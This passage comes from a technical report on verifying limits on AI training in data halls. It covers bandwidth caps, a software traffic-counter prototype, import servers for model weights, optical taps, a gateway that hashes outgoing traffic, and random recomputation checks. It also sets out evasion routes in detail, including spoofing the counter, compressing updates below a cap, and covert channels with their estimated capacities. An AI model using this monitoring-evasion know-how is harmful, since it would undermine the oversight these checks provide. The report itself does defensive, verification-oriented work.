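Amodo's 2026 device for single server trays, the removable units that make up a rack, is a prototype of this kind. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see its success as evidence that such limits are practical, and think it complements their own tests of whether a limit can distinguish training from inference. Amodo is also building a pilot recomputation system, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

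Moving the limit from pods to trays would take 16 times as many devices, because each of the reference hall's 25,000 eight-chip servers would need its own card instead of sharing one limiter per pod. The trays in a pod also have to exchange data quickly while they serve a large model. Either this traffic runs on a separate network without limits, or the card has to distinguish it from traffic that leaves the pod.

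### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a software counter, the weakest and cheapest kind of control in the table, and tested it on real workloads. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Every 15 seconds, a small program on each server sent a traffic reading to a central database, which raised an alarm if traffic exceeded 1 MB/s or 2 GB in an hour.

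For the forbidden work, they fine-tuned two language models, meaning they trained finished models further. One was Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 400 steps, and the other was a small mixture-of-experts model. In both runs, each chip stored only part of the model and fetched the rest from the others at every step. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. For the permitted work, they had Llama 2 70B answer questions, which produced around 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less.

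The alarm also caught their DiLoCo run, which moved about 100 GB instead of over 10 TB but still did so in large bursts.

The prototype raised alarms but did not slow traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would have kept the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, and their totals support this. Transferring 10 TB takes about an hour at 2 to 3 GB/s but would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. The 100 GB of the DiLoCo run would take 28 hours, so even that run would have been far slower than it was.

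An operator who prepared for the limit would do much better. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only basic DiLoCo, without the tighter compression of newer methods. If the operator could shrink updates to 0.22 bits per parameter, as Covenant-72B's results suggest, an update of the 8-billion-parameter model would be 220 MB. It would take under four minutes to send at 1 MB/s, and the servers could exchange nine an hour without reaching 2 GB. The limit is this high because image generation needs up to 700 KB/s. The verifier could set it far lower for a server that has declared only text.

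The result also does not carry over from a link between two servers to the edge of a hall. In the test, DiLoCo's bursts were at least 15,000 times as large as the average inference traffic. At the reference hall's edge, customers create about 5 Gb/s even in the compact format, while a 4-bit training exchange every 500 steps averages 0.54 Gb/s, about a ninth as much. An alarm that depends on training being the largest source of traffic would not work there.

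The test setup also differed from a real AI hall. The chips within each server communicated about 20 times more slowly than in a well-equipped training cluster, the models fitted on one or two chips, and nobody tested the optimizations that commercial services use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin postponed work on reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Training 1% of the parameters would shrink each exchange a hundredfold before any compression.

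Sarbakysh and Moskvin's most serious reservation is that the operator would run the counter on its own machines. They call this version trivially spoofable and think an average developer could mask violations without much effort. Under their protocol, the operator has to attest that the counter covers every link between the servers and that nobody has altered the readings. In the minimal version, the operator only promises this. In the stronger version, security hardware in the server signs the readings, but it cannot detect a link that the counter does not cover. They intend the software for building confidence within one country, where installing it would take a few weeks of engineering work.

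A verifier could make the counter harder to falsify by comparing it with another count of the same traffic, such as the one in the network switch at the far end of the cable. This helps only if the operator does not also control the switch.

Independent attackers are due to test stronger equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute, whose clusters run ordinary workloads. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper will limit the servers' traffic. One goal is to detect traffic above the approved threshold. The planned attacks include hidden network routes, flooding and physical tampering. The institute will set the test plan without showing it to Lucid first, and the results will be made public even if they are bad.

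Lucid Computing concedes that nobody has solved how to scale from sixteen chips to 100,000. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the cable path and proving that technicians have installed them correctly. It also cites a progress review by Amodo that rates physical security and tap installation as "not on track".

### Upload limits that protect model weights

In 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits to defend against model theft. The nearest precedent in commercial use is the limit on outgoing data in Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, a tier of safeguards for its more capable models. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin still described the limit as part of those measures, citing Anthropic's 2025 documentation.

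The precedent shows that a company can run a large AI service behind an outbound limit. It is weaker evidence on whether a limit would hold if the company itself tried to evade it. Anthropic's engineers want the limit to work and can investigate anything odd, while a treaty's verifier has to assume that the people who maintain the equipment may be trying to evade the limit.

Compression weakens this defense more than it weakens a cap on training. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit per parameter, possibly less, and then retrain the stolen model to repair the damage. Participants in a joint training run benefit less from compression, because every repair takes time from the training they are trying to speed up.

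At one bit per parameter, the reference model is 84 GB. It could leave the hall in a little over two minutes at 5 Gb/s, or in 37 minutes at 300 Mb/s. Making the theft last a year would require an outbound limit of 21 kb/s, but the hall's customers need more than 200,000 times that. For a busy hall of this size, a rate limit can only give the security staff time to notice unusual traffic and block it.

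### Loading a model through the cap

Some permitted transfers are as large as the forbidden ones. A pod has to load a model's weights before it can serve the model, and the reference model's weights take up 1.342 terabytes in 16-bit format. The table shows how long one copy would take.

| Cap | Rate | Time to load one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hall, sized for compact text | 5 Gb/s | 36 minutes |
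| One slow port | 1 Gb/s | 3 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's server limit | 8 Mb/s | 16 days |
| A pod's equal share of 5 Gb/s | 3.2 Mb/s | 39 days |
| Scher and Thiergart's pod limit | 1 Mb/s | 124 days |

A cap on the whole hall is only a nuisance when loading a model, because one copy of the weights can cross the boundary and then spread over the internal network. Caps on individual pods make ordinary operation impossible without an exception. Scher and Thiergart calculated that loading even the smaller Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that occasionally gives each pod a fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours, and leave the details to future work.

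Those details determine whether the cap is effective. Suppose the switch opens a fast link in both directions every 48 hours, for long enough to load the reference model. An evader's pods could then also exchange a full 16-bit update each time, averaging 62 Mb/s, or 62 times the cap. That would allow 45 exchanges in a 90-day run. Under the cap alone, even a 4-bit update takes 31 days, so the same run would allow only two or three exchanges.

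The fast link should therefore carry data only inward. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that model loading goes in one direction, unlike training. If outgoing traffic stays under the cap, the pod can receive a merged update quickly but cannot return its own in time. The link also needs to stay open only as long as the file takes to transfer, which is 107 seconds at 100 Gb/s.

Two simpler options are to excuse rare bursts or to judge traffic by its average over a longer period. Fitting the reference model into an average of 1 MB/s would require a period of about 16 days. An operator could then make a large forbidden transfer on the first day, and the verifier might not be able to call it a violation for another two weeks.

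Their third option is to pass weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which checks them before they enter the cluster. In a hall with pod caps, such an import server might work as follows.

1. The operator registers the model with the verifier in advance. The entry includes the file's size and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file.

2. The file reaches the import server over the hall's ordinary link or on an inspected drive. At this point it is still outside the pods.

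3. The server calculates the hash and compares it with the registered one. It could also load the model and run a few test questions with known answers.

4. If everything matches, a one-way link opens from the server to the pods and passes exactly the registered number of bytes.

5. The link closes, and the server records which pods received the file and when.

The hash shows that the file is the one the operator registered, but not what the file contains. If the operator registers a new version every day, the verifier has to ask what produced each one. Legitimate companies revise their models, so the agreement would need to limit how often new weights may enter. Frequent replacements would especially help someone who splits reinforcement learning between two sites, because the hall would then need only to send out text and scores and receive new weights.

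The import server is also an attractive target, since it holds the weights, the operator's most valuable file, and controls what may bypass the cap. Each party could supply its own server, and the link would open only if both calculated the same hash. But the operator may refuse to let a server made by a rival read the weights. The operator could encrypt them first. The servers could then still compare hashes, but they could not run the test questions.

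### Maintenance, telemetry and agents' tools

Software updates can use the same route, because they also go in one direction and come as files that the operator can register. Traffic that leaves the hall is harder to accommodate. Suppose each of the 200,000 chips reports 100 readings, such as its temperature and error counts, every ten seconds. At eight bytes per reading, this telemetry takes 128 Mb/s. If a computer in the hall combined the readings into one set per server per minute, the telemetry would take 2.7 Mb/s. That is negligible beside customer traffic, but it is still too much for a training hall with an outbound cap of 1 Mb/s. The operator there would have to send even coarser summaries.

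Crash reports are riskier because when a chip fails, engineers may want a copy of its memory, which may contain part of the model. An H100 has up to 80 GB of memory, so they would have to study the copy inside the hall or wait while it is sent out under the cap. Lucid Computing expects its design to disrupt interactive debugging, improvised software installation and direct access to databases, which would have to move to machines outside the pods.

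AI agents create another kind of traffic when they browse websites, call other companies' services and run code. Giving an agent inside a pod open internet access would make any list of permitted connections meaningless. Lucid Computing would therefore make each pod a pure inference appliance, which can only receive requests and return answers. To search the web, the model writes a short structured instruction as part of its answer. A program outside the pod carries out the search and sends the result back as a new request.

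This arrangement keeps most of the downloaded data out of the pod. The outside program can download a web page of several megabytes, discard the pictures and layout, and pass on a few kilobytes of text. The machines that run code for agents do not need AI chips and can be in another room. If they are inside the hall, their downloads still count toward the hall's cap.

The company believes that developers could comply with modest changes to their systems, but its random router makes agents harder to serve in another way. Each new request may reach a different pod, so it has to include the whole earlier conversation. For an agent with 100,000 tokens of history, every tool result must be sent with about 400 KB of old text. The bandwidth is manageable, but the computing is a bigger problem because the pod in the company's example can read at most 450,000 tokens per second, or four to five such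 requests. If it were serving 1,000 of these agents, each could use a tool only about once every four minutes. Under a cap without random routing, an agent could return to the same pod, which would still have its intermediate results in storage and need to read only the new text.

### Training across several declared halls

Not every operator who joins two halls is hiding something, since large companies such as Google already train across several of their own sites.

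They install such fast links so that halls can train a model together without losing time to synchronization. If two reference halls trained the reference model together with DeepSeek's largest batch, each step would take 0.083 seconds. Synchronizing at every step without slowing the training would require about 130 Tb/s in each direction, which is 26,000 times a 5 Gb/s cap.

Under the cap, the operator of two declared halls could use the same low-communication methods as an evader. A 4-bit update takes nine minutes to cross a 5 Gb/s link, which is enough time for 54 ten-second steps or about 6,500 steps of 0.083 seconds. By Rahman's formula for a 250-billion-parameter model, the halls would lose between 9% and 19% of their computation. If they have 400,000 chips in total, that is equivalent to switching off 35,000 to 76,000 of them. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments,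 so the real loss could be larger. A verifier cannot easily reduce this loss for honest operators alone, because a looser cap would also help hidden sites.

An agreement could deal with declared multi-site training in three ways.

**A ban** on training across halls would make any heavy traffic between them a violation, so the verifier would not have to work out what the traffic is for. Training would take longer in existing halls, since one reference hall needs 14.5 days for 10^26 FLOP, compared with about a week for two halls with a fast link. An operator who knew about the ban in advance could instead build one larger hall, if it could find enough electricity in one place. Finished models would still have to move from the halls that train them to those that serve customers, but an import server can handle this as an occasional one-way transfer.

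The operator may run a licensed link between two named halls if the verifier monitors both ends. Whatever leaves one hall should arrive at the other unchanged and in the same quantity. A volume cap is useless on such a link because a hidden site that exchanged 4-bit updates every 83 minutes would add only 0.54 Gb/s to 130 Tb/s, or about four parts in a million. The verifier has to compare fingerprints of the traffic at both ends, since equipment along the route could replace some of the data with an equal amount of other data and the byte counts would still match.

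This takes a lot of equipment. Even with the 1.6 Tb/s channels from the Istanbul trial, 130 Tb/s fills about 80 channels in each direction. The verifier could save money by checking a few at random, without letting the operator know which. If one of the 80 channels leads to a hidden site and the verifier checks four every hour, it has a 71% chance of picking that channel within a day and about a 99.98% chance within a week. These figures assume that a check always recognizes the diversion and that the operator cannot stop the diversion during checks.

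The verifier treats both halls and the cable between them as one declared site, and counts only the links that leave it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would support this. It defines chips as a "networked cluster" if they are in the same place, if the combined bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s, or if a network joins them to perform workloads together. An operator could not avoid a per-site limit on computing power by splitting the chips between two buildings, because both would count toward the same total.

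The bandwidth test in that definition would miss two halls that train together over a 5 Gb/s link. The third test would include them, but only if the verifier knew they were working together, which is what the monitoring is meant to find out. Operators of declared halls can state this themselves. In any case, the draft would allow such pairs little training, since a single reference hall reaches the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours.

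Treating two halls as one site works best on a campus, where inspectors can walk the cable and seal its ducts. A fiber that runs for hundreds of kilometers has splice points and amplifier huts that nobody can watch all the time, so the verifier would need monitors at both ends even if the agreement called the halls a single site. For distant halls, it is more sensible to count their chips together and license the link between them. Banning the link makes more sense where the agreement allows only inference, because those halls have no gradients to exchange.

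## Tapping the links and checking what they carry

Under a cap of 5 Gb/s, the reference hall could still hide model updates among its answers to customers and send them to a hidden site, because a device that only counts bytes cannot distinguish updates from answers. A tap records a fingerprint of everything that crosses the link, so the verifier can later pick any stretch of traffic and ask the operator which declared work produced it. If the hall has declared only inference, trusted machines should be able to rerun the customers' requests and get the same bytes. Rerunning those requests will not reproduce any part of a model update, however slowly the operator sent it.

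### Passive taps

A passive tap is a piece of glass with no electronics. The simplest kind is two optical fibers fused together so that a fixed share of the light passes from one into the other. In a 90/10 split, 90% of the light continues to its destination and 10% goes to the verifier's receiver. The tap adds no noticeable delay, needs no power and cannot change the data.

It does weaken the link, though. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), which can be added up along a link. If a fraction f of the light continues, the loss is −10 × log₁₀(f) dB, so 3 dB leaves half the light and 10 dB leaves a tenth. Each type of link has a loss budget, the most it can lose between laser and receiver and still work reliably. 400G-DR4, a common 400 Gb/s link, has a budget of 3.0 dB and runs over single-mode fiber, which has a core so thin that light can take only one path through it. The table applies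 the typical losses in Cankaya's research note to a 500-meter link of this type, the longest its specification allows.

| Source of loss | 90/10 split | 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| Light diverted to the verifier | 0.46 dB | 0.22 dB |
| Imperfections in the splitter | 0.20 dB | 0.20 dB |
| Two fused joints | 0.10 dB | 0.10 dB |
| 500 meters of fiber | 0.20 dB | 0.20 dB |
| Four connectors | 1.40 dB | 1.40 dB |
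| Total | 2.36 dB | 2.12 dB |
| Left of the 3.0 dB budget | 0.64 dB | 0.88 dB |

Both splits fit within the loss budget, but with little to spare. A direct cable with two connectors instead of four would free another 0.7 dB, while connectors that reflect too much light would cut the budget to 2.7 dB. Cankaya considers both splits feasible on single-mode links but calls a reserve below 1.5 dB marginal. Received light measured in Meta's data centers varies widely from link to link, and lasers fade with age, so he expects even half a decibel of extra loss to raise the failure rate across a large number of links.

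A 95/5 split takes less light from the link than a 90/10 split, but it also gives the verifier's receiver half as much. A typical laser for these links sends one to two milliwatts, so the receiver gets about 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts from a 90/10 split and 0.05 to 0.1 from a 95/5 split. One of the better laboratory receivers needs about 0.11 milliwatts at this speed. Most 90/10 taps deliver that much, but 95/5 taps don't and would need a more sensitive type of detector. At double the signaling speed, the best published receiver of the ordinary type needs about 0.33 milliwatts, which neither split delivers without an amplifier.

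Commercial taps come close to these figures. *Terminal Access Points*, a 2023 data sheet from Precision Optical Technologies, lists a 90/10 single-mode tap with a loss of 0.8 dB on the link and 12 dB on the verifier's side, so only about 6% of the light reaches the verifier. The company's 50/50 tap has a loss of 3.7 dB, more than the entire DR4 budget. In *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, a white paper from the fiber manufacturer Corning, Crook and Carpenter also treat a tap as another loss to fit within the link's budget.

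Many links inside a hall do not suit passive taps. A copper cable's signal cannot be split the way light can. Short links often use multimode fiber, which has a wider core, and Cankaya finds that only a 95/5 split on a direct cable would work on it. Google's newest pods send light both ways through the same strand, and the parts that separate the two directions already use up much of the signal loss the link can tolerate.

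### Why boundary links suit active taps

An active tap receives the signal, converts it to electronic data and resends it with its own laser, so the loss budget restarts there. Only the bits pass through, so any extra data the operator has encoded in the phase or polarization of the light is lost. A secret wavelength added to a declared fiber is also lost, because the tap resends only the channels it was built to handle. A passive tap would let both through. An active tap can also rewrite parts of each packet and control when the packet leaves.

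This processing adds delay, and a broken active tap cuts the link. The delay matters little at the boundary, since a language model typically needs 10 to 100 milliseconds per token and customers would hardly notice a few more. Traffic at the boundary is also light. Cankaya calculates that one unit of 256 chips can exchange 204.8 Tb/s with other units inside a hall, more than 300 times the 600 Gb/s that the whole reference hall sends to its customers.

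For the internal links, Cankaya would use passive splitters and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a device that records a small sample of its traffic. The operator would not know which fiber the verifier was watching, so any gradient exchange between units would risk detection. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per unit, or about $20 million for the reference hall's 780 units. He recommends starting with the boundary, where a verifier can afford to capture everything.

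### Hashes, commitments and coin flips

A tap that sent the verifier a copy of all traffic would reveal customers' conversations and trade secrets. The proposed designs instead send hashes, of the same kind that an import server would compare before a model enters the pods. A hash has a fixed length, usually 256 bits, and changing one bit of the data produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work out the input from its hash.

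A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. Once the verifier holds the hash of Monday's traffic, the operator can't claim on Friday that the traffic was something else, although the verifier still knows nothing about its contents.

Commitments also let two parties who distrust each other generate a random number together, using a coin-flip protocol. Suppose they need four random bits. The operator's device picks 0110 and the verifier's device picks 1011. Each device adds a long random string to its choice, hashes the two together, and sends the hash to the other device. The random string prevents anyone from finding the choice by hashing all 16 possibilities. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their inputs, and each checks the other's input against the hash it received. The result has a 1 wherever the two choices differ, which gives 1101. Neither party could adapt its choice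 to the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. A party that dislikes the result can refuse to reveal its choice, but the other party will notice.

### A packet's path through the Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device combines these techniques in an active tap. Cankaya and colleagues specified it in a paper that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. A large hall would probably have many of these devices, perhaps one per pod, so that no single device has to track every connection. A packet carrying part of an answer to a customer would pass through a device as follows.

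1. The server sends the packet over the internal network to the gateway. The packet is not yet encrypted, because the machine that encrypts customer traffic stands on the far side of the gateway, toward the outside world.

2. A component called an active warden cleans the packet's headers, the fields that tell the network how to deliver it. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so the operator could use them to send messages. For example, when a server opens a connection, it chooses a 32-bit number from which to start counting the bytes it sends. The warden replaces this number with one from the coin-flip protocol. If the server starts at 5,000 and the coin flip gives 812,000, the warden adds 807,000 to every count the server sends and subtracts 807,000 from every acknowledgment that comes back. It also sets all padding to zero.

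3. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot signal through the gaps between packets.

4. A hash processor calculates one hash for the contents of this packet and its neighbors. It leaves out the headers, since operators rarely store them and could not reproduce the hash later without them.

5. The packet continues to the encrypting machine, the hall's outer router and the customer.

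6. The hash travels to the verifier on a separate fiber that carries only hashes.

Customers' requests take the same route in the opposite direction. The two parties' devices generate the random values in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order, so packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. A fixed rule, such as starting every count at zero, would also stop the operator from sending messages in this field, but it would let outsiders predict the numbers and hijack connections.

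### Checking the other party's devices

The gateway would be simpler if both parties could trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. In his system draft, Cankaya notes that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

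The gateway avoids the problem by letting each party use its own devices and watch the other's. The verifier relies on the hash processor, and a splitter on the processor's output fiber gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator has the original traffic and can calculate the same hashes on its own machines, so it would notice any extra or altered bit.

The hash processor could still leak information through the timing of the hashes or through small changes in the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a device controlled by the operator, which resends them on a fixed schedule. Another splitter after that device returns a copy to the verifier, who can check that the operator has not altered any hashes. Splitters on the cleaned traffic let both parties confirm that the warden used the agreed random values.

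Only the simple optical parts have to satisfy both parties. A splitter contains no logic, and an inspector can examine the fused glass under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either party can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory. His draft also keeps timestamps out of the tap's output, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a message. Each party instead records when each hash arrives.

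Engineers still have to work out what happens when the devices disagree. Cankaya lists the alarm as an open question because a state that can tamper with a processor might also be able to block or fake the signal that reports the tampering.

### Recomputing a sample

The verifier holds only hashes, so the operator has to keep the traffic and be able to find the data behind any hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If the hall sends an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this in an index, along with the prompts that led to both answers.

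The number of packets per hash is a compromise. One hash per packet would mean storing an enormous number of hashes, while one hash per month would force the verifier to recompute a month of work to check it.

The check takes place in a verification cluster, a small group of computers with no other connection to the outside. Cankaya's system draft puts the cluster inside the operator's facility, so that confidential data never leaves, and describes roughly the following procedure.

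1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the cluster over a one-way link.

2. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes, the index entries, and the records needed to repeat the work.

3. At least three computers receive identical copies. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the remaining one. Each computer hashes the data and compares the result with the hashes that the verifier sent.

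4. Each computer has the declared work rerun and compares the new output with the recorded one.

5. Each computer also checks whether the work complied with the agreement, for example by using only permitted models.

6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves over a link that both parties watch. When there is no violation, it might contain nothing but the challenged hashes.

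Step 4 needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either party to trust fully. In the draft, a simple trusted computer therefore gives the AI chip the inputs of a calculation but not the output the operator has claimed. Without that output, a compromised chip can reproduce it only by doing the calculation correctly.

If the operator cannot supply the data, or the data does not match the hash, the operator fails the challenge. A rerun that gives a different output is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the cluster and the parties investigate. The draft does not specify how they would settle such cases. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, but that an operator could exploit a verifier who accepted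 every fault as an accident.

Exact reruns are difficult because chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually the choice of a token. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is spread over the chips, and how many requests the chips process together. In Cankaya's proposal, the operator records these details along with the exact weights, and only the number of requests changes while the hall is running. He has reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, without optimizing for speed. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* also discusses replay on hardware identical to the operator's, using an isolated copy of the operator's system. If reruns are not exact, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, in which the operator could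 hide some data.

### How many challenges it takes

The number of challenges needed depends on the share of traffic that is illicit, not on the size of the hall. The table shows how many random challenges give the verifier a 95% chance of hitting at least one piece of a hidden update to the reference model. These numbers hold if the sites exchange updates every 500 ten-second steps, each hash covers the same amount of data, and the cluster always recognizes a piece of an update.

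| Size of the update | Hall sends 5 Gb/s (compact text) | Hall sends 600 Gb/s (text with packaging) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per parameter | 27 | 3,350 |
| 0.22 bits per parameter | 510 | 61,000 |

A compact format therefore makes the taps more effective, as well as the cap, because the verifier has less ordinary traffic to search. If the verifier made 100 challenges a day at 5 Gb/s, it would have a 45% chance of finding the smaller update within a day and a 99.97% chance within two weeks. Hashes don't expire, so the verifier can also go back to old traffic when it has better software or a tip from an informer.

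This check works only on outgoing traffic, because customers write the incoming prompts and files, which can't be recomputed from earlier data. A hidden site could disguise its updates as customer uploads, but the hall would still have to send its own updates out. Some outgoing data, such as chip temperatures, can't be recomputed either. Cankaya and colleagues would have the agreement limit how much of it may leave.

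Cankaya's fallback for the verification cluster is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the operator prove that a declared calculation gave a certain output without revealing the model or the data. The verifier's machines would then not have to handle the operator's secrets. But the method is slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Such proofs also work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

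### Encrypted traffic

Customer traffic normally travels encrypted. According to Cankaya's research note, companies often decrypt it at their own network sites before it reaches the data center, but the gateway paper assumes that it arrives encrypted. The design works in both cases, as long as the gateway is on the hall's side of the machine that decrypts the traffic.

Some operators also encrypt traffic between machines inside the hall. The gateway would then hash the encrypted data, and the operator would have to store each session's key with the data. The operator could give the key to the verification cluster after the session ends. But a key looks like a random number, so an operator who chooses it freely could hide a message in it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys through coin flips. In the simple form of that protocol, the verifier would learn the keys too, which is acceptable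 only if it never obtains the encrypted data.

Confidential-computing hardware is a more serious obstacle. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes how such hardware creates a protected area inside a chip and lets outsiders verify which code runs there. This builds on attestation, in which a chip proves facts about itself, such as that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. The protected area hides its keys even from the operator, so the operator can't hand them over for a later check.

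The parties could agree to leave the tapped links unencrypted. An active tap could instead decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, which would add complexity and delay. The checks could also run inside the protected area, but then a rival state would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cankaya favors unencrypted links and argues that taps protect customers against a dishonest operator in another way, by recording all the data that leaves. This protection is weaker than confidential computing, which is meant to make theft impossible. The taps would reveal a theft only afterward, and only if someone checked the right traffic. The operator would also have to store its customers' data for as long as the agreement requires, which conflicts with some services' promise to keep no logs.

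For now the problem mainly concerns Nvidia, which plans to encrypt more of the traffic between its chips. As of April 2026, Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips did not encrypt this traffic. The problem may grow if governments demand stronger security for AI. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people met in Berkeley to discuss verification and found a possible conflict between taps and the encryption required under Security Level 5, a proposed standard of protection against the most capable states.

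### Costs, precedents and prototypes

In a research note, Cankaya estimates that the parts for tapping the boundary of a 200,000-chip site would cost $885,000. The parts are about 150 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. They could handle 60 Tb/s, 100 times the estimated customer traffic of 600 Gb/s. The taps would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of a comparable data center, xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. Two FPGAs and four transceivers, costing about $12,000, would be enough for the estimated traffic.

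The estimate covers materials only, without the verification cluster, engineers' salaries or physical security.

Storage could also cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case for 100,000 chips, in which every token is sent in its own packaging and the operator keeps everything for a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, or €45 million for the reference hall. In the compact format, a year of answers from the reference hall takes up about 19 petabytes, and the drives to store them would cost about €340,000.

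Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has 60 FPGA-based devices in Frankfurt that tap its network and timestamp each message precisely. European law requires such records, and traders sometimes have an interest in hiding what they did. A German network card built around an FPGA is approved to handle secret EU and NATO information. These examples show that the components are fast and reliable enough, but not that the whole arrangement would work between rival states. The exchange owns its taps, for example, and its traders cannot install devices to check them.

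The gateway is much less mature. Cankaya and colleagues tested the idea in a software simulation that handled about 39 Mb/s, and a single 100 Gb/s link would need around 2,600 times that speed. They doubt that speed will be an obstacle, because ordinary Google servers process 37 Gb/s of network traffic in software. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch that can keep up with 100 Gb/s, but their design assumes that everyone trusts the device. Cankaya considers a warden built directly into the circuits of an FPGA more suitable for a treaty, because it is harder to sabotage before delivery, but nobody had built one as of June 2026.

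No full hardware demonstration of the gateway existed when the paper appeared, and none is publicly known as of December 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention taps by Ulyssean and Amodo, but neither company is known to have published a test in which two distrustful parties check each other's devices. Entrepreneurs First, which invests in start-ups, lists Ulyssean as a 2025 company that makes software and hardware for AI data centers. Amodo has published a comparison of tap technologies and, in mid-2026, was still studying whether passive splitters work at modern link speeds.

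The European testbed with 16 H100 chips is due to include prototypes built on FPGAs and on programmable network cards. Participants at the Berkeley workshop considered the cards easier to experiment with and FPGAs more secure. Lucid Computing stresses that the testbed will not be good enough to verify a treaty.

### The operator's objections

An operator has reason to worry about a rival's equipment on the only route in and out of its hall, partly because the hashes could reveal secrets. Nobody can reverse a hash, but the verifier could guess likely messages, hash them and look for a match. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier would need to hash only the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary.

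Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a message has to be to prevent this. They assume the attacker has a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware. In a month, the chip could try every combination of up to about four tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position. They therefore recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a single hash covering many packets.

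A hash that covers only ten tokens may not be safe. A language model often has only a handful of likely next tokens, and a verifier who knows the model and guesses the prompt could rank them. With ten candidates at each position, ten tokens allow 10 billion combinations, which the same chip would try in a fraction of a millisecond. A hash that covers 100 packets is much safer, because even with only ten candidates for each, there would be 10^100 combinations.

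The operator might also fear that an active tap would change the data passing through it, for example to corrupt a training run or customers' answers. Cankaya proposes putting splitters before and after the tap so that the operator can compare the two streams. The operator would discover a change only after the altered data had arrived, too late to undo it. The verifier might also smuggle in a manipulated tap among the inspected ones, so both parties would have to watch the devices from the factory to the hall.

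A failure that cut off the whole reference hall would cost about $54,000 a minute, based on Cankaya's estimate that a 256-chip unit earns about $100,000 a day from its answers. He expects taps with spare components to be as reliable as the network around them. This is plausible for the hardware but untested for a system that also has to stop when two parties' devices disagree.

The verification cluster is the most sensitive part because it is where computers trusted by the verifier handle the operator's weights and its customers' data. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. For instance, the verifier's computer could deliberately return a wrong verdict, and the resulting failure would leak one bit to the verifier. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many such failures to tolerate before they investigate. The cluster may need only three racks, so guards can protect it more strictly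 than an entire hall. But a large agreement would require either many such clusters or a secure way to bring data from several halls to a shared one, and Cankaya reports that the workshop's participants considered transferring confidential data into these facilities a key challenge.

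## Signals and hidden data that escape the taps

A tap checks only what it receives as data. Information can also leave the hall as radio waves or vibrations that never enter a tapped fiber, or inside permitted traffic in a form that the checks accept. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. But two sites that train together have to exchange enormous updates, so a leak helps them only if it is fast enough.

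One exchange a day is a generous threshold, because with ten-second steps it means 8,640 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the original DiLoCo experiments. Sending the reference model's 4-bit update (336 GB) once a day takes 31 Mb/s, or 1.7 Mb/s if the operator can compress updates to 0.22 bits per parameter. The table compares the main channels, from slowest to fastest.

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Time for a 4-bit update | Time at 0.22 bits per parameter | Main countermeasure |
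|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked hardware failures | 1,000 bits a day | 7 million years | 400,000 years | Checks on failure rates |
| Radio leakage from memory, 3 meters away | 1 kb/s | 85 years | 5 years | Metal enclosures, jamming |
| Number of packets per time window | 11 kb/s | 7 years | 5 months | Fixed packet counts |
| Radio leakage through a concrete wall | 100 kb/s | 10 months | 17 days | Metal enclosures, jamming |
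| Hidden device sending vibrations through steel | 17 Mb/s | 43 hours | 2.4 hours | Inspection, air gaps |
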